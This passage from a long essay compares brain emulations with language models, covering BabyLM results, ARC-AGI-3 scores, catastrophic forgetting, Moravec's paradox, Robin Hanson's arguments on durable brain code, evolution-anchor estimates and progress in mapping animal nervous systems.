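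Attempts to give small models richer experience have had little success. The 2025 round of BabyLM had a track for models that learned from captioned pictures as well as text. The only entry scored 27 on the visual tests, while the organisers' baselines scored 49 and 50. In another track, a larger model gave the small one feedback on its writing. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that such interaction was not yet as effective as training on ordinary text. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports a similar result for dialogue.

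Captions and automated feedback are poor substitutes for a child's experience, though. A child chooses where to look, drops a spoon to see what happens, and asks about it. Small models also seem to gain little advantage from the kind of speech children hear. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same score on BLiMP, a grammar test, as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn in different ways.

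Evolution also gave the child a starting point. The genome has no room for a brain's connection strengths, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, argues that it can specify only the brain's general design, its learning method and some basic instincts. Epoch AI puts the brain's processing at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations per second. Over the billion or so seconds before the age of 30, this comes to:

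**10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations**

Leading AI systems use more computing to learn than a human brain does, and far more data. Epoch AI reasons that if their methods were as efficient as the brain's, they would already be superhuman, so the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks. It doesn't have better ones for every task, since a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer hard questions about them.

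Some researchers try to give neural networks an artificial starting point. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) describes training a network on structured data first and then on language. An emulation copied from an adult brain wouldn't need this substitute, because it would already include whatever the brain gained from evolution and childhood.

An employer has reason to care how much experience a brain emulation or a language model needs to learn something nobody has written about, such as how one firm likes its reports. Both arrive already trained, so the number of words each needed to learn English matters little. A language model can pick up a firm's practices quickly, and can often code an invoice correctly after seeing three others with the firm's own expense codes in its prompt.

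This quick learning depends on a lot of slow learning beforehand. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits behind it develop only after a network has seen 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and they found that BabyLM models could not reliably learn this way. Adults depend on earlier learning too. An accountant, for example, understands a new tax form quickly because she has filled in a hundred others. A fair comparison would therefore test an experienced adult against a fully trained model in a situation new to both.

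### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, designed a benchmark for this kind of contest. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expresses the hope that it will allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. The benchmark, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 small computer games, each shown on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so players have to rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

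The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

**level score = (human's actions ÷ AI's actions)²**

The human figure comes from a slightly better-than-average player among those who finished the level on their first attempt. An AI system that takes twice as many actions as that player scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, so a system that equals the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. The score measures how much experience a system needs, regardless of how much computing it does between actions.

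Every game can be solved by some people, but not necessarily by everyone. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

AI systems scored poorly in March 2026 but improved quickly. The table lists official scores in order of release. The middle rows come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The last row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

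| Model | Official score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at the March launch) | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference lay in what the model kept between moves. In the standard set-up, which gave 62.7%, it keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, called the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's system preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets long. The news site EconoTimes still gave the same two figures on 28 October 2026.

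Memory made more difference than longer thinking. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7% in the standard set-up with reasoning effort at maximum. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The same two features raised its score to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly five times the official 7.8%, but the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a tripling, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

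The standard set-up is better for ranking models from different companies, because each gets the same help, but the adapter seems fairer for a comparison with brains. A person playing the game remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, and customers can use Astra's memory features too. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general settings that any customer can use, if testers report them along with the cost. He reasonably objects to software built specially for the games. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game and 0% on another.

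A high score could still come from practice at this type of puzzle. Companies developed their later models after the format became public, so they could have trained them on thousands of similar games. The Decoder describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. When one of these games combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. This doesn't prove that Anthropic trained for the benchmark, and Astra may be different, but it is a reason to test the models in other ways.

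Even so, brains have lost most of the clear lead they had in March. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But the foundation designed the games to take people about 20 minutes at most, and Astra can get through 20 minutes using notes and condensed reasoning, without changing any of its weights. It is uncertain whether this ability extends to much longer learning, such as an accountant's first year in a new firm, which contains about 2,000 hours of experience.

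### Why new learning overwrites old

A model could store a year's experience by updating its weights, but the update may damage what it learned earlier. Suppose a tiny network predicts how many hours a tax return will take. It has one weight for foreign income and one for rented property, and it adds whichever apply. Both weights are 5, so it correctly predicts 10 hours for a client with both.

The network then trains on a new client, who has only foreign income and whose return took eight hours. Training raises the foreign-income weight from 5 to 8, which makes the new client's prediction right but raises the first client's to 13. Weights of 8 and 2 would have been right for both clients, but training on the new client alone left the property weight unchanged because it didn't affect that client's prediction.

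Training a language model on something new can damage what it learned before, because each of its billions of weights helps with many tasks. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in neural networks in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. People forget too, but a French speaker who learns Spanish doesn't lose her French within a week. According to a well-known theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them, often during sleep, so that the cortex can gradually integrate them with older memories.

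Engineers use replay as well. If the tiny network trains on both clients in turn, it settles on 8 and 2. *FOREVER* (2026) models its replay on the forgetting curve, which describes how human memories fade with time. Replay needs old examples, which a company may no longer have or be allowed to keep. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) examines replay in which the model generates the old examples itself. The company then doesn't need to store them, but the model can't replay anything it no longer produces.

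AlphaEdit, a 2025 method for correcting facts in a language model, allows only changes that preserve a chosen set of old answers. In the tax example, the old client's total stays at ten hours if one weight rises by as much as the other falls, so the network goes directly from 5 and 5 to 8 and 2. But both weights are now fixed, and the network can't learn a third client who doesn't fit them without getting one of the first two wrong. A large network has much more room for new answers, though every protected answer uses up some of it. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) is about this trade-off between stability and plasticity.

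A third approach is self-distillation, which *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) applies to this problem. The model answers questions while it can see a worked example, then trains to give similar answers without the example. Because the training targets are the model's own words, they disturb its other abilities less than text from another source would. The method can make permanent only what the model could already do with the example in view.

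Google's Titans, from 2025, adds a separate memory whose weights change while the model reads. Surprising text changes them most, and older contents gradually fade. Google tested it on models with under a billion weights, mainly to handle very long texts, which is still far from learning a profession.

It is also hard to check that a model has forgotten nothing. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites work on models that handle both images and text, which kept their accuracy after further training but lost the connection between their answers and the images. An employer who checked only whether the answers were correct would miss this. Continued training can also make a model lose its ability to learn, as it did with the networks that Dohare and colleagues trained on thousands of tasks.

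On-the-job learning would raise the price of machine software too, because each firm would need its own set of weights, or at least a small set added to a shared one. Even a complete private copy would need far fewer chips than an emulation.

Learning on the job is therefore where the brain's advantage looks most secure, but there is little direct evidence of its size. The most useful experiment would put a person and a model in the same job for a year and compare how much each improved. Notes and searchable records might replace most of what the person learns. The AI agent in the Stockholm café lost track of its old orders despite having them, but it was using an earlier model.

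### Skills that evolution had longest to improve

People find it hard to multiply two ten-digit numbers but easy to pick out every cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at outlining objects in pictures until the 2010s. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that formal reasoning is easier to automate than perception and movement. The roboticist Hans Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals see and move, and much less time to improve arithmetic.

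Epoch AI thinks a skill's age alone doesn't show how much evolution has improved it. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. A skill must also have mattered greatly for survival and reproduction, or selection would have done little to improve it. Epoch AI adds that machines can make up for worse methods with more data. This helps with language, because there are trillions of written words to learn from, but there is no comparable record of what a plumber's hands feel.

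Epoch AI suggests a way to guess which skills evolution has refined. If a skill is highly refined, nearly everyone should be about equally good at it. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, but metabolic efficiency doesn't vary that much between people. Skills that vary widely among equally trained people should therefore be easier to automate. On this basis, Epoch AI expected AI to take over abstract research, programming and parts of senior management before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

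Epoch AI calls the picture speculative, but it fits events better than Hanson's ranking of tasks by how tangled they are. That ranking put moving objects among the easier tasks. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving a longstanding problem in mathematics. AI has done less well at management. Hanson's reasoning for giving old and stable tasks to brains is much like Moravec's.

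Robots allow an unusually clean comparison of software, because a person can control the same robot as a program, by remote control. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, competitors wrote software for a simulated robot that had to do 50 household jobs, such as picking up rubbish and cooking hot dogs. The organisers gave them 10,000 demonstrations, 200 for each job, recorded by people controlling the same simulated robot. The winning entry scored 26%, including credit for partly finished jobs. Since people could do the jobs with that robot, the low score was due to the software rather than the robot's body.

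Robots do better when they can practise a narrower task. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. Practice had more than doubled their output on some of the hardest tasks. These are the company's own figures. Both results are from 2025, so they set a minimum for what robots could do in 2026.

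An emulated plumber would keep her skill but would need a body. Her brain learned to control human muscles and interpret signals from human skin, so she would have to adapt to a robot's joints and sensors. People adapt to tools and artificial limbs, which suggests she could too. Cost is a greater obstacle. Thinking faster wouldn't make a pipe drain faster, so she would have to run at roughly human speed, at $40,000 an hour. A living plumber could apply the same skill by steering the robot from home for an ordinary wage.

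### Copying a learner or borrowing the method

An emulation would have the brain's advantage in learning only if its builders reproduced the rules by which connections strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear. With the right wiring but the wrong rules, an emulated accountant might prepare this year's tax returns perfectly but be unable to learn next year's law. Or she might learn the new law but forget the old one, as artificial networks do. Either way, she would share the main weakness of today's language models while needing at least a thousand times as much computation.

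Anyone who builds an emulation that can learn must first measure the brain's learning rules well enough to reproduce them. This would also help competing AI developers, who could then try those rules in a network that contains nobody's memories. The genome is small, so the inherited part of the brain's learning method may be compact enough to borrow. Replay is an early example of such borrowing, since some versions of it are based on the brain.

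Borrowing the brain's learning rules might fail, because they may depend on its sparse wiring, many cell types and constant activity. A network that reproduced all of these could need as much computing power as an emulation. But if a network that needed less could use the same rules, an employer could have software that learned an office's habits as fast as the accountant does, without scanning her brain.

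## Are human minds underrated as software?

Hanson's case for brain code rests on three arguments rather than on one ability such as learning. He argues that the usual reasons for expecting human minds to lose are weak, that a well-fitted old design is very hard to replace, and that old technologies survive wherever people have varied uses for them. He made these arguments before large language models were in wide use, so each can be tested against later events.

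### Why people expect brains to lose

On 24 August 2017, Hanson asked his Twitter followers which current kind of software would be most like the bulk of software in the distant future. The next day he asked which kind would win where if all future software resembled either the software in human brains or the software people write now. Only a quarter thought human-like software would lose badly to the kind people write now. Hanson concluded that people expect human-like software to lose mainly because they expect entirely new kinds of software to appear.

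This surprised him, given the usual arguments that other software could be free of human biases, scale better, remember more reliably, communicate over wider scopes, be easier to understand and modify, and follow formal theories of learning and decision. People could claim these advantages for familiar software as easily as for any imagined new kind. If the advantages were decisive, people should expect payroll programs and similar software to beat human-like software, but most of his followers didn't. Hanson inferred that these arguments hadn't persuaded them, and that they instead believed the space of possible software is huge and competition will eventually find something better in it. That belief counts against every present kind of software, so it doesn't show that brains are worse than their known rivals.

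The polls are weak evidence. People who follow Hanson are not typical even of people who think about AI. Twitter polls let people choose from a few short answers but not explain their choice, so Hanson had to infer their reasons by comparing responses to two questions, which different people may have answered. The second question also mentioned only software "we write now", so someone thinking of neural networks had no obvious answer to choose.

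His argument can do without the polls, though, because one can check the supposed advantages against the software that has since done best.

| Supposed advantage over brain code | Written software | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Free of human biases | Mostly | No, they pick up many from human text |
| Scales up easily | Yes | Yes |
| Reliable memory | Yes | Only in outside records |
| Communicates well over a wide scope | Yes | Partly |
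| Easy to understand | Often | No |
| Easy to modify | Often | Mostly no |
| Follows formal theory | Sometimes | Hardly |

Language models lack most of these advantages, yet they can draft a contract or calm an angry customer, which hand-written software never managed. So the list was a poor guide to what would succeed, as Hanson suspected. But this gives little support to the case for brain emulations, because language models aren't emulations either.

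Whether language models were the new kind of software that Hanson's followers expected depends on whether "new" refers to method or behavior. The method was not new. Hanson had counted trained software among the familiar kinds, and Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, two months before the polls. But no program in 2017 behaved like a present-day language model, so by that standard his followers were roughly right, though they may not have been able to explain why.

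Hanson also pointed out that a new kind of software starts at a disadvantage, because nobody has yet invested in it or adapted other systems to it. Language models largely avoided this, because existing graphics chips suited them and they could work with documents written for people.

### Minds as cells

Hanson compares human minds with the cells of large animals to show that competition doesn't always eliminate an old design. On Overcoming Bias, he distinguishes general systems, which work in many settings, from specific ones, which fit their own setting closely. A grid of streets is general, while the lanes of an old town have adapted to local hills, wells and markets. When several specific systems have adapted to one another, a rival has to replace the whole set at once.

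Cells are such a set. Those in the human body differ in volume by a factor of at least 100,000, so the basic design works at many sizes, but evolution apparently couldn't produce a single cell large enough to compete with a large animal. Large animals therefore consist of many small cells that keep their equipment for living alone, even though it uses a lot of resources. Hanson thinks replacing cells would take a search nearly as long as the one that produced them, and evolution has not completed that search in half a billion years. He expects human minds to last for the same reason, though other software would still have a place, as bone and blood fluid do in a body made mostly of cells.

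Hanson adds that specific systems hold their position only while their surroundings change modestly, a condition that may undermine this argument. Moving a brain onto chips would change a great deal at once, including the speed of signals, the price of memory and the possibility of copying. Brain code is adapted to limits that would no longer apply. Its social surroundings, such as language, law and firms, would change much less at first, so the argument is stronger there.

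Some readers doubted that cells are wasteful. One suggested that making molecules gains little from scale, and that having many cells gives an animal spare parts. Hanson replied that standard calculations in chemical engineering do show gains from scale. If the reader was right, cells have lasted because they are a good design, and their survival is not evidence that inferior designs can last.

Another reader instead compared the human body with a factory. Few factory jobs need a human body, as opposed to a human mind. The body was also an old, finely adjusted package of parts, but engineers replaced its muscles with steam engines and electric motors that have almost nothing in common with it. This comparison seems closer to the case of minds than Hanson's does, because people did the redesigning.

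#### Growth

The most quantitative reply concerned economic growth. Evolution's total effort grows slowly, so a search that took half a billion years would take a comparable time to repeat. Human effort grows much faster. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's figure of fifteen years for the current doubling time of the world economy. With steady doubling, each period produces as much as all earlier periods together, and the output of the next *T* years compares with all past output as follows:

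**future output ÷ past output = 2^(T ÷ 15) − 1**

Over 100 years, this ratio comes to about 100. Growth was slower in the past, so the true ratio is smaller, but the next century would still produce far more than all earlier centuries combined. The reader concluded that repeating old work would soon be affordable, and that designs would become entrenched only after growth slowed, perhaps when people were spreading gradually through the stars.

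Hanson preferred to measure time in doublings of the economy rather than in years. He said he was trying to describe the early part of an AI era, when people will be tempted to use whatever already works, and that he couldn't see many doublings ahead. This narrows his claim considerably, because if the economy doubled every month, as he thinks an emulation economy might, ten doublings would take less than a year. The reader who had objected to entrenchment said he had been imagining a long period of calendar time, and found Hanson's comparison with old software systems more convincing than his comparison with cells.

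Hanson added that coordination is an obstacle. One firm may do best by matching existing standards even if the whole world would gain from redesigning everything. A sensible replacement for English spelling, for example, wouldn't be hard to invent, but nobody gains by adopting it alone.

#### Designers and specialists

Several readers objected that evolution gets stuck where designers don't. Evolution works by small changes, each of which must survive, so it can't cross a stretch of bad designs to reach a better one. A designer can start again from scratch. Hanson answered that every search method gets stuck to some degree, and that intelligence makes escape easier but still not easy. One reader pointed to West Germany's rapid growth after the Second World War as a case where destruction had cleared away entrenched laws and economic arrangements. The arrival of cheap language models may be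 a milder shock of this kind for office work.

Readers also asked how long the parts of a future system would remain human-like if owners gained by specialising them. Hanson replied that every entrenched system faces the same pressure. Cells support his point, since a nerve cell and a skin cell differ greatly but share most of their machinery. But an animal's cells also work mostly for the animal's survival rather than their own, and many self-destruct when neighbouring cells signal them to. One reader thought other software could be subordinated in this way more easily than human minds could. Hanson thought modest changes to human minds could allow a lot of self-denial, because people already put their own interests aside for organisations.

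### The price of repeating evolution's search

These replies turn on how large evolution's search was. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated this in 2020 as the upper end of a forecast of when AI might transform the world. *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* explains that her figure counts the computation done by all animals, from the first with neurons to modern humans. She multiplied a guess at the computing done by all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment by the time since neurons appeared:

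**10²⁵ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations**

Most of Cotra's figure comes from tiny creatures such as worms, because there are so many of them. Later calculations based on the energy available to animals gave upper limits of 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰, a little below Cotra's figure.

Running 100,000 H100s for three months at 40% of their peak speed performs about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Even a training run of 10²⁷ operations would be 100 trillion times smaller than Cotra's estimate. If the largest runs grew fourfold every year, they would take 23 years to reach that estimate, and developers would run out of money and electricity long before then. Cotra also forecast that better methods would reduce the requirement, but only to about 10³⁶ operations by 2100.

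Someone repeating evolution might also have to simulate the animals' surroundings. A participant in the discussion of *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* thought this would add little computation. One could ignore the worms and give each human-sized creature the equivalent of a graphics card, which is enough for nearly photorealistic scenery, and shortcuts might reduce the computation by a factor of a million. Even then, the search would remain far from feasible.

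According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2025 review by John Crox found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth in effective computing power, which also counts better algorithms. But an error in growth rates can't explain a gap of 100 trillion. Engineers built systems that write programs and prove theorems, and they did far less work than evolution did.

This weakens the cell analogy, which assumed that a rival to the human mind would need a search nearly as long as the original one. Part of the explanation is that training searches much more efficiently than natural selection. An animal's whole life yields very little information about its genes, mainly how many offspring it left, and that number doesn't isolate the effect of any one of its thousands of genes. When a neural network predicts a word badly, the training procedure calculates which way to adjust each of its billions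 of weights. The next word then provides another correction.

Hanson had expected a long search because he saw the mind as "a vast storehouse of tricks", as he put it in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* He said there were no five magic equations that would make machines smart at everything. Language models suggest that he was half right. The equations for training one fit on a page or two, and engineers didn't have to discover the tricks one at a time. But the trained weights may well hold a vast storehouse of them, such as the neurons that Han and colleagues found for particular kinds of problem.

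Comparing operations also underrates what evolution produced, because machines have not matched all of it. Robots still do poorly at household jobs that most adults find easy. A better test of the cell analogy would be how much computing it takes to match human manual skill, which nobody knows yet.

### What human writing carries over

Language models may also have needed so little searching because they started with the results of earlier searching. Every sentence in their training text came from a human brain, at least until AI systems began writing so much. In his 2017 post, Hanson allowed for ways of moving brain code other than emulation, and training on human text may be one.

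Training a language model on human text resembles distillation, with millions of people as the teachers. One person can convey only a little of what is in their brain through language, but humanity together conveys far more: Qwen3's training text amounts to roughly 340,000 years of one person's non-stop speech.

How much brain code gets through depends on where human ability comes from. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people outdo other apes mainly because they accumulate knowledge and pass it on. If so, writing contains much of what makes a skilled worker valuable. It certainly contains more than facts, since models trained on it already encode a rich model of human values and moral reasoning, according to the LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*.

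But reading teaches more about what people concluded than about how they got there. Published research mostly describes the approach that worked, with little about the ones researchers abandoned or when they gave up on each. This may be one reason the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment were good at carrying out research but bad at noticing that an approach had failed. Nobody has tested this explanation, and better training on long projects could remove the weakness whatever its cause.

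The brain's software includes both what evolved and what a person learned, and text seems to capture much more of what was learned. The small BabyLM networks did not acquire a child's way of learning from training on the kind of language children hear. Text also contains little about how to keep one's balance or how hard to grip an egg. A language model is therefore a partial copy of what brains know, running on a different learning system.

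Baillie Gifford's *AI isn't coming for your job, it's coming for your mind* (2026) presents a more ambitious view from the researcher Michael Muthukrishna, who treats AI as a new system of learning alongside cultural evolution and individual experience. In his view, AI searches the whole record of human culture for patterns that the other two would not find. His example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017 with strategies that centuries of play had not produced. Human players studied those strategies and made measurably better decisions afterwards.

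AlphaGo's successor counts against the view that machines depend on copied brain code. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, but AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, learned only by playing against itself, and it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. However, Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise millions of times without anyone judging the results. Programming and mathematics are partly like this, but negotiating a merger isn't, so machines still have to learn it mainly from the human record.

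Some commentators have suggested that language models could fill the role Hanson gave to emulations, since they are copyable imitations of people. They aren't emulations, but employers may not care about the difference. If models can learn most of the skills a job needs from text, brain code can remain valuable while demand for emulated brains stays low.

### Old technologies that stay in use

Hanson argues from the history of technology that old technologies can remain in use long after new ones appear, an argument that doesn't depend on how hard brains are to redesign. People invented cities some ten thousand years ago, but only about half of humanity lives in them. Cars and planes haven't ended walking, and builders still use wood although they have steel. In other cases, the new technology largely replaces the old. Asphalt carries far more traffic than gravel, and new versions of a program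 soon replace earlier ones.

Hanson explains the difference by comparing the new technology's average advantage with how much that advantage varies from one use to another. If it varies a lot, the old technology will still be better for many uses. He thinks mental work is about as varied as work can be, and so is the software that might do it. Emulations should therefore keep many jobs for a long time even if machine software becomes better on average.

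The size of the average advantage matters more than this summary suggests, because emulations keep the jobs in which they are still cheaper. Suppose the cost advantage of machine software varies among jobs along a bell curve, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. If machine software is typically 100 times cheaper, it is between 10 and 1,000 times cheaper in about two-thirds of jobs.

| Typical cost advantage of machine software | Share of jobs that emulations keep |
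|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 10 times | 16% |
| 100 times | 2.3% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

With a tenfold disadvantage, emulations would still have about one job in six, which is close to the future Hanson imagines. He thought his scenario would remain relevant even if emulations earned only 10% of the world's income. With a thousandfold disadvantage, they would have about one job in 740. At the memo's estimated running costs, the disadvantage would often be at least that large, so variety alone would leave them with few jobs. However, the invented spread could be too small, because some jobs may have requirements that no machine software can meet at any price, and a bell curve leaves those out.

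Hanson applied similar reasoning to living people. Their hardware disadvantage affects every mental job alike, so it could plausibly push them out of nearly all such jobs quickly, however good their software is. He expected emulations to avoid this because they would run on the same chips as their rivals, but he made that prediction before anyone had estimated that one emulation might need 20,000 of those chips.

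#### One big invention

According to Hanson, a technology is most likely to displace its rivals when it comes from one or a few key innovations with a simple common core. A sudden invention of artificial general intelligence would fit this description. He imagines one research team finding a few insights and soon having a system that does nearly every mental task better than everything else in the world. He has called this view "pretty crazy", though not impossible. Progress in computer science has come in steps of about the same size as in other fields, and this step would be far larger than any in recent memory.

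*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to the method behind such judgements. It would be sensible to judge whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would wipe out humanity by working out what the explosion would do, and strange to ask whether such a sudden event fits past trends in economic growth. The post argues that past trends can't rule out a rapid advance in AI either, if a mechanism for one exists. Hanson replied that his critic had appealed only to uncertainty and offered no other basis for estimating how fast things would change. The reply is fair, but neither of them had a tested model of how AI would improve.

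Events since then fit neither picture well. No single team left the others behind. Several companies have released models of similar ability within months of each other, and those abilities have grown through a long series of improvements, as Hanson would expect. But these models share a simple core, and the same basic method now handles translation, programming, legal drafting and mathematics. Hanson had pictured automation as many separate tools, accumulated slowly, and language models seem too broad to count as just another of those tools.

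Software markets may also concentrate more than Hanson's examples suggest. One reader of the exchange observed that just three to five products hold most of the market for operating systems, browser engines or search engines, and expected one AI system to hold at least 40% of its own market. People use both wood and steel because different buildings need different materials, but a general program costs almost nothing to copy into a new use, so its owner has good reason to extend it to jobs where a specialised rival was slightly better.

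### The case against brain code

In *Lena, or the road not taken* (2026), the machine learning theorist Mikhail Belkin argues that there will probably never be economic demand for simulated brains. He starts from Sam Hughes's short story *Lena* (2021), in which companies run millions of copies of a man named Miguel, made from a scan of his brain. The copies drive vehicles, write reports and translate. Belkin points out that AI systems are already taking over each of these jobs, while nobody has scanned a human brain in enough detail to copy it.

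He expects this because evolution did not select for brains suited to modern work, so an emulation would carry "legacy code" from a long struggle to survive. He accepts that human minds are uniquely flexible and that no other species can do arithmetic, but he notes that people do it badly. He thinks using a simulated brain to write programs makes no more sense than using a living one for long division.

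Hanson had already answered this kind of argument by pointing out that the same reasoning would predict that cells, which evolved to live alone, could never succeed as parts of an elephant. Long division is also a convenient example, because nobody doubts that machines should do it. But people designed courts, sales meetings and management around human minds, so brains aren't obviously unsuited to them. Belkin's other argument is harder to answer. He says that nobody needs to simulate a human to distil what humans do, which accurately describes how language models learned to translate and write reports.

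The LessWrong memo focuses on efficiency. Brains evolved under severe physical limits and could use only the learning methods that chemistry and nerve fibres allow. Much of their computing serves functions that abstract thought doesn't need. The memo also describes the brain as overparameterised, meaning that it has far more adjustable connections than its experience could require. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds and has some 170 trillion connections, or 170,000 per second of life. Qwen3's largest version, by contrast, has 235 billion weights and was trained on about 150 tokens per weight. The memo concludes that even a distilled emulation would inherit the brain's inefficiencies and that purpose-built AI would outclass it.

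The last of these supposed faults might be a strength, since a surplus of connections may be part of the reason brains need much less text than language models do. Belkin's own earlier research helped show that networks with more weights than they need to fit their data can still perform well on new examples, sometimes better than smaller ones. The brain's learning method may also be close to the best possible, and removing the sense of smell and other unneeded functions might save less than a factor of ten. If so, the method would be well worth having, but engineers might borrow it without simulating nerve cells. The efficiency argument therefore counts more against emulations than against the ideas in brain code.

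### Hanson's later views

Hanson has changed his mind somewhat about the timing of AI, but less about the value of human minds. While writing *The Age of Em*, he asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in 20 years. They typically said 5–10% of the way to human ability, so he calculated that the rest would take two to four centuries. Later, on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he discussed reaching full human-level AI within 60 to 90 years. The conversation also covered how emulations compare with language models, how brains compare with old software systems, and why success at chess and routine tests is a poor guide to AI's economic effects.

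His confidence in the emulation scenario has risen and fallen. In the book, he gave at least a 5% chance that his analysis would usefully describe the future. In a later post, he raised this to 80%, partly because of the arguments about durable technologies and well-integrated brain code. He also offered to bet on it at even odds.

Hanson was more cautious in a 2026 interview, Info-Tech's *Robin Hanson*. He said he had come to fear, and perhaps expect, that the future in *The Age of Em* would arrive later than he had hoped. He still saw a "substantial chance" that emulations would be the first human-level AI. He also gave the scenario at least a 1% chance, but he meant this as the minimum that would justify writing a book about it, so it isn't directly comparable with the 80%.

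Hanson remains unconvinced that there will be a sudden takeover. In a July 2024 debate, he put the chance of AI destroying humanity at below 1%, while Shapira put it at about 50%, according to Shapira in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira debate AI x-risk*. They disagreed about economic growth trends, the role of culture in human intelligence and what can be learned from the evolution of larger brains. These questions also bear on how hard the human mind would be to replace.

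In the Info-Tech interview, Hanson repeated a version of his argument about durable technologies, predicting that language, law, trade, money and bureaucratic organisations would last indefinitely. But he also said that when subsistence farmers couldn't keep pace with the Industrial Revolution, industry found other ways to produce food instead of waiting for them. An entrenched system can last a long time because it is hard to replace, but sometimes the rest of the economy stops using it. Human minds could lose work in the same way if firms reorganised around machines instead of finding a substitute for each worker.

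Hanson's attention has meanwhile shifted to culture and morality, the subjects of most of the dozen posts he published between mid-September and late October 2026. Only one of them, "Don't Other AIs", mentions AI in its title. In the interview, he encouraged people to think of AI as humanity's descendants. That fits his 2017 post, which claimed only that human-like software was at least as likely as its known rivals to have winning descendants, not that human minds would stay as they are. A language model trained on human writing could arguably count as one of those descendants, even though nobody copied a brain to make it.

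## Would emulations arrive before machines had taken the work?

Hanson's case for lasting brain code is strongest if emulations arrive while people still do most of the valuable mental work. An emulation could then take over a person's job without anyone redesigning the job, because firms, laws and habits would still suit human minds. Machine software would have to displace emulations running on the same chips, job by job. If machines take most of the work before the first emulation runs, emulations will have to displace cheaper software in firms that have already reorganised around that software.

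### How far emulation has got

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed wiring maps, recordings of brain activity and working models for five species. The table combines their findings with fly maps from 2026.

| | Nerve cells | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once | Behaviour reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All, in about ten animals | About half the cells | Zigzag crawling |
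| Fruit fly | 166,000 | All, including the nerve cord | Tens of thousands of cells | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Swimming to follow a moving scene |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1% of the cells | None |
| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain | Tiny areas, in patients | None |

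A wiring map does not guarantee an emulation. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but nobody has emulated the worm yet. This is partly because neurons also influence each other without direct connections, by releasing chemicals that drift to their neighbours. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues (2023) activated worm neurons with light and watched how others responded, across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from those expected from the wiring.

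Worms are also hard to record. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and no current program can track all the cells. The best recordings cover half the cells in a worm held still and less than a third in one that moves freely. Another group trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modelling the biology. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds, which is useful for research, but an emulation doing a job would have to run for hours.

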